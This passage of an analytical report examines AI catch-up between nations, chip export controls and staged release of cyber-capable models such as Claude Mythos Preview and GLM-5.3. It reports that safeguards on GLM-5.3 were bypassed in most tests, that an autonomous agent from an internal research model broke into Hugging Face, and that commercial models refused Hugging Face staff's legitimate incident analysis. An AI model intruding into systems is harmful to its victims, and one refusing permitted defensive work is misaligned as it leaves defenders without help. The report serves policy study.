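from September. This is a fragile forecast, since it assumes that two fitted trends continue unchanged, and one of them is for leaders who had just released several unusually strong models.

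Raschka's figures suggest that the leaders sped up in the autumn. The proprietary frontier first reached 323 on 9 June and jumped to 337 on 1 September, so it rose by less than 14 points in the twelve weeks before that jump. In the next thirteen weeks, including the jump, it rose by more than 31 points, to 368. Points on the index may not be equally hard to gain, but the gain more than doubled, which is a large change.

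A follower can keep the same lag in months and still fall further behind in ability if the leaders are improving faster, and this may be happening. The flagship open models that Raschka lists from 2024 to 2026 were between 64 and 175 days behind on release, with no clear trend, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag. A month later it was 93 days behind, but any lag grows between releases. The 31-point gap is stronger evidence that the leaders are pulling away, because it is more than twice what the leaders had gained all summer.

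Every lag on Raschka's list is measured back from a follower's release, so the list covers only gaps that have already closed. The GPT-3 timetable counted forward from the leader's model until others matched it. Nobody can complete such a timetable for Claude Fable 5.2 yet, because no open model had reached its score by 3 December.

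## Catching up between nations and what governments can change

No leader in AI has ever stopped and let a follower catch up, so any estimate of catch-up time is a judgement. The AI Futures Project supposes that the follower country is four to eight months behind and would need about twelve months to catch a leader that halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to explain why catching up can take so much longer than the follower's current lag. In its model, followers catch up by copying, which slows as they near the leader because little is left to copy.

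### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

In the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month. The follower also learns from the leader through channels such as papers, distillation and departing staff, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap.

Let $a$ be the monthly progress from the follower's own research, $G$ the gap in capability, and $\delta$ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower moves at speed $a + \delta G$. If the leader halts when the gap is $G_0$, the gap shrinks at that speed:

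$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(a + \delta G)$$

The solution is

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}$$

and the follower draws level when this reaches zero. The catch-up time $c$ is therefore

$$c = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

where $u$ compares what the follower was getting from the leader with what it was getting from its own research at the moment of the halt.

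Suppose that the follower had been keeping pace until then. Both countries were moving at speed $a + \delta G_0$, so the leader had passed the follower's present level $\ell = G_0/(a + \delta G_0)$ months earlier. That is the lag. The follower now has the same distance to cover, but it slows down on the way, and it takes longer by a factor of

$$\frac{c}{\ell} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

This factor is 1 for a follower that copies nothing, and it grows with $u$.

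If the lag is six months and catching up takes twelve, the factor is 2, which requires $u$ to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies $3.9/4.9$, or about 80%, of the follower's progress. In units where both countries gain one unit a month before the halt, the follower is six units behind and gets 0.8 of a unit each month from the leader and 0.2 from its own work. Six months after the halt, it has covered 4.1 of the six units, but its speed has fallen by more than half, so the last 1.9 units take another six months.

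The formula also shows what happens if a government weakens either source of progress on the day of the halt.

| Change, with the same starting gap | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Half the diffusion | 16.3 months |
| Half the follower's own research | 16.4 months |
| No diffusion | 29.5 months |
| No research of the follower's own | Never |

In the last row the follower closes about 13% of the remaining gap every month and never quite reaches the end.

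The 80% follows from two numbers that forecasters chose rather than measured, and it changes a lot if the lag changes. Gan works through the whole range of lags, keeping the catch-up time at twelve months.

| Lag | Share of progress from diffusion | Added by cutting own research 10% | Added by cutting diffusion 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 0.4 months | 0.8 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |
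| 8 months | 58% | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |

The lags that various groups measured in 2026 span this whole range, so we can't tell from them whether chips or secrecy would be the better target. The catch-up time is even less certain. Mozilla's growth rates implied a catch-up time shorter than the lag, whereas Gan assumes that followers slow down once the leader stops. Gan's assumption seems more plausible for a follower that depends on copying, but nobody has tested it.

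It also matters how long a restriction has been in place. If the leader keeps moving at speed $\nu$, the gap drifts towards

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

With the units above, permanently halving diffusion would double the gap from 6 units to 12 and the catch-up time from 12 months to 24. Permanently halving the follower's own research would widen the gap only to 6.8 units and raise the catch-up time to about 17 months. The follower would copy more as it fell further behind, and this would make up for most of the lost research. Diffusion therefore matters more in the long run, if it closes a fixed share of the gap. The gap would adjust slowly, taking about ten months after diffusion halves to move halfway to its new level.

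### How a pause uses up a lead

Two countries might agree to pause, which would keep the gap between them fixed. But if data centres keep growing during the pause, either country could restart in secret with more computing power than it had when the pause began. In Gan's fuller model, where compute doubles every six months, a follower that breaks the agreement on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If both countries kept the agreement for a year before the follower broke it, the follower would need 8.6 months, and after two years it would need 5.7.

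The other country therefore has less and less time to notice. Gan puts this into a game with invented payoffs. An agreement that holds is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only the 1 from a race if inspectors catch it in time. With a probability $p$ of being caught, cheating pays no better than keeping the agreement when

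$$p + 3.2(1-p) = 2.5$$

which gives a $p$ of about 32%. If inspections would expose a cheat at an average rate of $m$ times a month, the chance of catching one within $w$ months is $1 - e^{-mw}$. So halving $w$ means doubling $m$ to keep the same chance.

In the game, inspections reduce each country's payoff from the agreement by $27m$. At the start, the reduction is 0.86, which leaves a payoff of 1.64, comfortably better than a race. After two years, the reduction is 1.8, which leaves only 0.7, so both countries would rather race. The break-even point is month 18.9. Halving the reduction would move that point to month 31.8, while doubling it would mean neither country would sign at the start.

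These dates depend on payoffs for which there is no evidence. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, which the model doesn't support. A follower that passes the paused leader has nobody left to copy, and its own research is slow. In the scenario, a leader that ignores the breakout and waits out a full three-year pause still reaches the most advanced AI first.

Comparing different kinds of follower is more useful than the dates. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. So a leader can have much more time against one rival than another, even when both are equally far behind.

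### Controls on bought and rented chips

Chip controls mainly affect $a$, because a country with fewer chips can do less research of its own. The United States introduced broad controls in October 2022 and strengthened them a year later. The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, says the controls aim to restrict both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them.

Chinese companies could still rent AI chips abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The 2023 rules barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether renting counted.

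A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 explicitly covers renting. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Existing data centres above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies if somebody else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, which would otherwise have been an easy way around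 it.

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a TechCrunch calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Together, those chips can perform at most roughly $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. At 40% of that rate, a company could repeat GPT-3's training run in about twelve days, but a run ten thousand times larger would take more than 300 years. The limit applies to one data centre or to linked ones, so a company might try to spread its work over several unlinked centres. This would suit small experiments much better than a large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange results.

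The legal basis is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency used to advise companies that its export rules did not cover selling computing time, and that it had supported a bill to let it regulate such sales. The agency now says the 2023 rules covered renting all along.

In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country that loses half its compute to such controls loses only 29% of its research speed. In the simple formula, that lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 14. Controls on new purchases do less at first, because the follower keeps the chips it has. When Gan halves the growth of the follower's research capacity in the fuller model, the catch-up time rises by only 1.3 months. The rule on renting may have an effect sooner, because it can take away computing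 power that Chinese companies already use.

The early evidence is second-hand. Tom's Hardware repeats reports that Z.ai has postponed releases because it can't get enough chips, and that data centres in Asia have capacity they can't sell. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that if Moonshot lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips, it would expect to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now. The unsold capacity is the most persuasive evidence, because a data centre has no obvious reason to turn away customers it could legally serve.

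Tom's Hardware also suggests that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months. It made this forecast when the rule was at most a few weeks old. American developers had sped up in the autumn anyway, so a wider gap alone wouldn't show that the controls had worked.

### Do controls make followers more efficient?

Critics of the controls say that scarcity leads Chinese companies to do more with less. Their main example is DeepSeek, whose R1 appeared in January 2025, days after the Biden administration announced worldwide licensing for AI chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* calls the timing ironic, because a Chinese company made AI much cheaper just after Washington had tried to control its spread. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion from the critics, writing in a passage quoted by ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's releases made export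 controls "even more existentially important".

Both reactions make sense, because a more efficient method makes every chip more valuable, including those the controls block. If a country loses half its compute, scarcity would have to make its methods twice as efficient as they would otherwise have become to cancel out the loss. The leaders would also have to fail to copy those methods, which is unlikely when companies like DeepSeek publish so much. With twice as many chips, DeepSeek might have found the same methods and trained a better model.

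A better objection is that controls give Chinese chip-makers a protected market. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and every company that does this makes American controls less effective later. For now, Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next chip will do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China could compensate by using more chips, but only if it can make enough of them. Washington has also tried to limit the market for Ascend chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes official guidance from May 2025 that using them risked breaking American export rules.

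### Measures against copying

Secrecy, security and measures against distillation affect $\delta$. The American government has done less in these areas than on chips. The January 2025 regulation also created an export control on the weights of advanced models, but the government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule abolished it. The government issued September's joint advisory against distillation, but developers provide most of the practical defences themselves.

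Those defences would reduce only the part of $\delta$ that comes from distillation, and nobody knows how large that part is. Suppose distillation accounts for a quarter of what the follower learns from the leader, and every American developer stops nine-tenths of it, the low end of Anthropic's estimate for its own safeguards. Then $\delta$ falls by 22.5%, and the catch-up time rises from 12 months to about 13.6. To get close to the 16 months that would result from halving diffusion, American companies would also have to restrict papers, conversations and job changes, which would slow the spread of ideas among those companies too.

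The two kinds of policy also overlap. A follower needs chips to train on the answers it has copied, so chip controls probably lower $\delta$ as well as $a$. Measures against distillation make a chip shortage worse, because followers must then use their own chips to generate training data.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

In Gan's model, knowledge flows only from the leader to the follower, but American companies also learn from Chinese papers and open models. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry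 said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

The draft exempts anything already published in a paper or released as open source, which a licence requirement could not make secret again, so the controls would hardly affect what American companies have learned from China so far.

Under the draft, future open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, which is easier than normal licensing but still lets officials refuse. Chinese companies now decide for themselves whether to post a model's weights. The draft would let the government stop a particular release, for instance if the model is unusually good at attacking computers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

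### What a national lead is for

A country that is ahead in AI can try to win, or it can use up its lead by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time to learn how to make them safe. He writes that extra time would have been of little use in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but that today's models are worth studying.

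Amodei believes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the means he supports: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes coordinating with China on safety without relaxing export controls. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. These measures would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, although this doesn't make his argument wrong.

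Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. Several people in Washington told her that a bigger lead would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how big. Chinese models have trailed American ones on general measures for the past year, yet people keep saying that China is catching up or even winning. She thinks they find other reasons to worry, most of which aren't relevant to frontier AI. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the chips that China lacks. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

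She is right that a lead with no target size can never be large enough, but it is possible to set a target by first deciding how long a slowdown should last. In the scenario with a six-month lag, American companies could halt completely for twelve months before China drew level, which is enough for one of Amodei's extra years but not two.

They could slow down for much longer than they could halt. In the units used earlier, if a leader drops to half speed, its lead shrinks from 6 units towards 2.2 and stays there, because a follower that gets most of its progress from the leader slows down too. The leader eventually falls behind only if it moves more slowly than the follower's own research, which runs at a fifth of the leader's original speed. At half speed, a year's worth of development takes two years. But if the leader then halted, the follower would catch up in about 7 months instead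 of 12. Amodei's warning is therefore too strict if China depends on copying as heavily as it does in the scenario, and about right if it doesn't.

How a country widens its lead also matters. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a tension in asking the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at once. The two are compatible if the lead grows because China slows down, but not if American companies race ahead first, since that brings the dangerous models sooner and uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide. Abiri (2025) similarly argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries that give up safety rules to go faster accept a lasting risk for an advantage that others will erase within months. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which had shrunk from nine percent to two in thirteen months. That evidence is now out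 of date, but a lead of six or nine months would not change his argument much.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what it would be leading in. The country with the best language model may not have the most drones or factories, and only a specific advantage, such as attacks the other side can't detect, would change what one country can do to another. Bauschard also worries that a very large American lead could make Chinese leaders think their chance was slipping away, and that they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects while they still could. Measures that give American developers more time could therefore also start a conflict.

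The hardest problem for anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety is that the follower may carry on after the leader finishes. Gan's scenario starts from the pessimistic assumption that full-speed development by one country alone has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If both countries race, the chance is 80%, and if the leader pauses for twelve months to do safety research, it falls to 29%. But these figures assume that the leader's success also ends the danger from the follower's AI. If the follower carries on, the chance is 99% with a race and 94% with the pause. The follower's own safety work then matters far more than the leader's head start. The 94% would fall to 62% if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to 47% if it kept its slower programme but also adopted half of the leader's progress on safety. A government that restricts diffusion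 to widen its lead would therefore want to let safety research spread.

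## Who is delayed when a capability is withheld

One reason to withhold AI knowledge is to maintain a lead over another country. Another is to keep a dangerous capability from criminals and hostile governments while others prepare for it. But those preparing often need the same capability. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to the company that wants to repair them and to the thief who wants to break in. Withholding the model delays both, but not necessarily by the same amount.

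### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. For attackers, it matters whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. It also matters whether they can apply it, since they may never read the paper or may lack the money and skills it requires.

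Defenders face the same two hurdles and several more. Somebody has to look for a remedy, an effective one has to exist, and it has to reach everyone at risk at a bearable cost. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. The developers of Grover, a fake-news model, used its detector to screen out the articles it could recognise, and the rest were harder to detect.

Publication makes the most difference to people of middling ability, who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A group as capable as the original researchers could find the result on its own, and a group with no skills can't use it even after it is published.

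Withholding a capability delays people who could use it but could not produce it themselves, and who they are depends on what the developer withholds. Withholding a deep insight that only a handful of scientists could have had delays nearly everyone able to use it. Code matters more to less capable groups, since a skilled team can rewrite it from the paper. Model weights matter most to people who could not pay for the training. A ready-made tool can be used by people with hardly any expertise, so withholding it delays them too.

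### Why software security was a doubtful guide

OpenAI described GPT-2's staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the software's maker, allows time for a repair and then publishes. OpenAI's critics also drew comparisons with computer security, and one of the Brown students who rebuilt GPT-2 pointed out that software flaws often stay private for only about a month.

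Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure works well for software flaws because software has some unusual features. Programmers can often write a repair, or patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

Other fields lack these advantages. Knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world.

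Much misuse of AI exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update will change that. A detector might catch the fake, but it would have to run on ordinary calls, which would mean false alarms and surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion is not a complete case for secrecy.

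By 2026 the ability that worried developers most was finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders can patch a flaw, and knowing about it is then of little use against updated machines. But patching one flaw doesn't remove a model's ability to find others.

### Three groups that wait for different lengths of time

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models some of these factors using three groups. When a developer withholds a capability, skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign release. Defenders are many separate organisations, often short of money, and have fewer of these options. Opportunists are attackers who use only what is easy to get.

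Commey assumes that a group finds a substitute at a constant rate of $\lambda$ times a year. The chance that it still has none after $t$ years is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the model is worth $q$ to the group, releasing it at once raises the group's expected capability at that date by

$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

because release makes no difference to those who would have had a substitute by then. The table takes Commey's baseline rates, looks one year ahead and sets $q = 1$ for everyone.

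| Group | Substitutes found per year | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | About 0 | Very long | About 0 | Nearly 1 |

Withholding a model hurts defenders more than it hurts skilled adversaries whenever the model is equally useful to both and the adversaries find substitutes faster. These adversaries are often the people that withholding is meant to stop.

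The developer may still be right to withhold the model, because opportunists gain the most from its release. Suppose a unit of capability does as much good with defenders as it does harm with skilled adversaries. Release then produces a net benefit of $0.50 - 0.39 = 0.11$ from those two groups. If a unit of capability does more than about a ninth as much harm with opportunists as with skilled adversaries, release makes things worse overall, ignoring its other effects. On these numbers, the case for withholding depends mainly on how much damage unskilled people could do.

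If adversaries instead found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, the comparison would reverse, and release would add 0.82 for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, and release adds slightly more to the adversaries' side.

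Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey chose the baseline figures for illustration. Several groups found lags of four to eight months for open models in security, but those lags are the time between releases, which is weak evidence of when a particular gang or hospital could use a substitute.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that each group finds its substitute independently. When a competitor posts the weights of an equally good model, everyone, including opportunists, can download it on the same day. The opportunists' rate is then far from zero, and withholding the original model delays them only until the competitor's release.

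Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute for the model. Withholding the model doesn't remove that substitute, but it can leave domestic defenders without a tool they could have used. The developer then needs another reason to withhold the model, such as preventing misuse by opportunists or being unable to recall the weights once they are released.

### How much a head start is worth

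A developer can try to separate the groups by giving defenders the model before anyone else. Such a head start protects them only if they find and fix their problems in time. Let $\mu$ be the rate at which selected defenders finish this work, $\lambda_S$ the rate at which skilled adversaries find a substitute, and $\tau$ the length of the head start in years. The chance that a given defender finishes before adversaries have a substitute and before the public release is

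$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that the defender beats the adversaries if neither has a deadline, and the bracket accounts for the public release. At baseline, $\mu$ is 2.5, so defenders take almost five months on average. A one-year head start then succeeds about 70% of the time.

| Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average time | Chance that a one-year head start works |
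|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 70% |
| 4.8 months | 3 months | 38% |
| 24 months | 12.6 months | 26% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 11% |

A longer head start hardly helps in the last case. Even if the developer never released the model, the chance of finishing repairs in time would be only one in nine, because adversaries would usually find a substitute first. A developer that wants to protect people may do better to pay for repairs than to lengthen the head start.

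The formula is also optimistic in assuming that every repair works and that none of the selected defenders leaks the model. It covers only those defenders, so a high figure does not mean that a hospital outside the group is protected.

### The best policy depends on the assumptions

Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time:

- hosted or gated access, with no public release
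- a head start for selected defenders, followed by open weights
- open weights at once, with safeguards that make the model refuse some harmful requests
- open weights at once, with very few restrictions.

Skilled adversaries can strip the safeguards from an open model, but Commey assumes that safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

At baseline, the head start does best, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Its ideal length is 1.72 years, but the calculation only considered head starts of up to two years, so this is not a recommendation. If there is almost no opportunistic misuse, safeguards have little to prevent, and weights with few restrictions do best. With moderate misuse, open weights with safeguards do best. The head start is best at higher levels, and permanent control is best when misuse is severe and adversaries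 are slow to find substitutes.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and weights with few restrictions in 6.8%.

These shares count only the combinations of inputs that Commey chose to try, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. When Commey narrowed the ranges of the inputs, the share for controlled access fell to 7.7%, and when Commey widened them, it rose to 32.3%, almost equal to the share for open weights with safeguards. Many of the wins were also close, including nearly a fifth of those for the head start.

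The comparisons within the grid are more informative. Controlled access won in 25% of the combinations with the slowest adversaries and 13% of those with the fastest. It won in 32% of those where openness brought the smallest benefits unrelated to security, such as privacy and competition, and in 7% of those where it brought the largest. These benefits therefore affected the ranking at least as much as delay did, so people who agree about attackers can still disagree about release.

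### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose security skills had so impressed AISI. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to twelve launch partners for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations got access at launch. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations on 2 June. SecureWorld's *Alert* puts the eventual total at about 200, and notes that Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June.

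The launch partners make much of the software that other companies depend on, so a fix by one of them can protect many users. But several kinds of defender were left out. Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese- and Russian-controlled companies, including Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky, from using any of its models. Independent security researchers did not get access either, although they find many of the flaws in large companies' software and earn rewards, called bug bounties, for reporting them.

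Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, uses these exclusions to estimate the benefit of access. The study compares the twelve partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Mosk chose Chinese firms because none of them could have had the model during that time. Other Western firms would have been more similar to the partners, but some may have received the model in June, and Anthropic did not publish their names.

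For each firm $i$ and month $t$, Mosk counts the flaws $N_{it}$ that became public in the firm's products and estimates

$$\log(1 + N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,(\text{access})_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ accounts for each firm's usual level, $\delta_t$ for anything that affected every firm in the same month, and $\beta$ is the extra growth at firms with access. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.784, and since $e^{0.784} \approx 2.19$, disclosures at these firms more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 more flaws a month per firm, on top of the usual 29. Serious flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier number.

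### What happened to each group's software

| Whose software | Who could search it with Mythos Preview | What happened after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 Glasswing firms | Their own security teams | Disclosures more than doubled relative to Chinese firms |
| Other non-Chinese firms | Some organisations from April, about 150 more from June | Disclosures also rose, mostly after the June expansion |
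| Chinese firms | Not the firms themselves | No comparable rise |

The increase at the Glasswing firms seems to come from new discoveries. Their own teams found 32 flaws a month per firm, up from about 4. The median wait between a flaw getting an official identifier and becoming public fell from 75 days to 22, whereas it would have been long if the firms had been clearing out old reports.

Disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, a smaller increase than in the comparison with Chinese firms. The shorter period may explain most of this difference. The comparison with non-Chinese firms has to stop in May, before those firms might have gained access, and the difference from Chinese firms was also small in the first two months.

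Chinese firms are also an imperfect match. The 27 that Mosk names averaged about five flaws a month before the launch, far fewer than the Glasswing firms, and Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days. The increase is still about 90% with only those 27 firms as the comparison group. Repeating the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier shows no effect, which is reassuring.

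The partners' gains also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. For a typical researcher in this group, the decline was about one flaw every two years. Some of the benefit therefore reached companies without access. The estimate is uncertain, partly because the decline may have begun before the launch.

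### Did the head start prevent attacks?

The number of flaws that attackers exploited in the Glasswing firms' products did not change much after the launch, even though the share of newly disclosed flaws exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, from 1.4%. Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Total disclosures rose from roughly 380 a month to 850, so the share exploited within three months fell from 1.7% to 0.8%.

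Attackers were therefore not using the added flaws. Fixing them may prevent attacks later, but the data do not show this yet. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks, but the counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

Most of this evidence also comes from before attackers could download a comparable model. Mosk can follow flaws for a full three months only if they became public by June, and for one month only if they became public by August. More fundamentally, the study measures what access did for defenders. It can't show how many attacks the restriction prevented, because there is no comparison case in which Anthropic released the model to everybody in April.

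Finding flaws may no longer be the slow part of getting them fixed. Mosk found that vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but this covers only flaws that had been made public. In their first month, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, and most were not yet public. The 13 firms disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take about 21 months, although the comparison is rough because other organisations contributed to the 10,000.

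Some defenders moved much faster. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and its engineers' improved methods for directing them and filtering out false reports. An organisation without such engineers would probably get less from the same model.

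### An open model ends the head start

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which built working attacks nearly as often as Mythos Preview on one demanding test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model.

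Two weeks is very little time for repairs. With Commey's baseline rates, a head start of that length works only about 9% of the time. For Anthropic's partners, the gap between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights was nearly five months. If a partner needed 4.8 months on average, as in Commey's baseline, the chance that it finished within five months is

$$1 - e^{-2.5 \times 5/12} \approx 65\%$$

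*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) says that the restricted release gave defenders a head start before malicious actors had comparable models. That is probably true of opportunistic attackers. It is harder to know whether it is true of state agencies, which may have had good models of their own or stolen someone else's, and would not have announced it.

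Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, whereas the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Some opportunists will give up at the first refusal, but given these results, Commey's assumption that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse may be too generous for GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, to help them.

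*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is a fair point against the most alarming predictions, but that is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

The same kind of open release can also help defenders whom hosted services turn away. In July an autonomous agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Commey reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The providers' safeguards,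 presumably designed to stop attackers, delayed the staff, who finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

### Security fixes that reveal the flaw

Fixing a software flaw can reveal it to attackers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix as soon as Mozilla adds it and see roughly where the flaw is. Users remain exposed until they receive the next version. Attackers have always been able to exploit this interval, called the patch gap, but doing so took time and rare expertise.

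*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether an open model could do this. The team gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. It produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could have stolen files from someone's computer just by getting them to visit a prepared web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

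Several details make the result less alarming for now:

- The $1,000 leaves out the preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including early tests and building a realistic environment, and a criminal might have to repeat part of that.
- Against the most recent versions, every attack also relied on another flaw that nobody had published. The team reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.
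- Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on those too.

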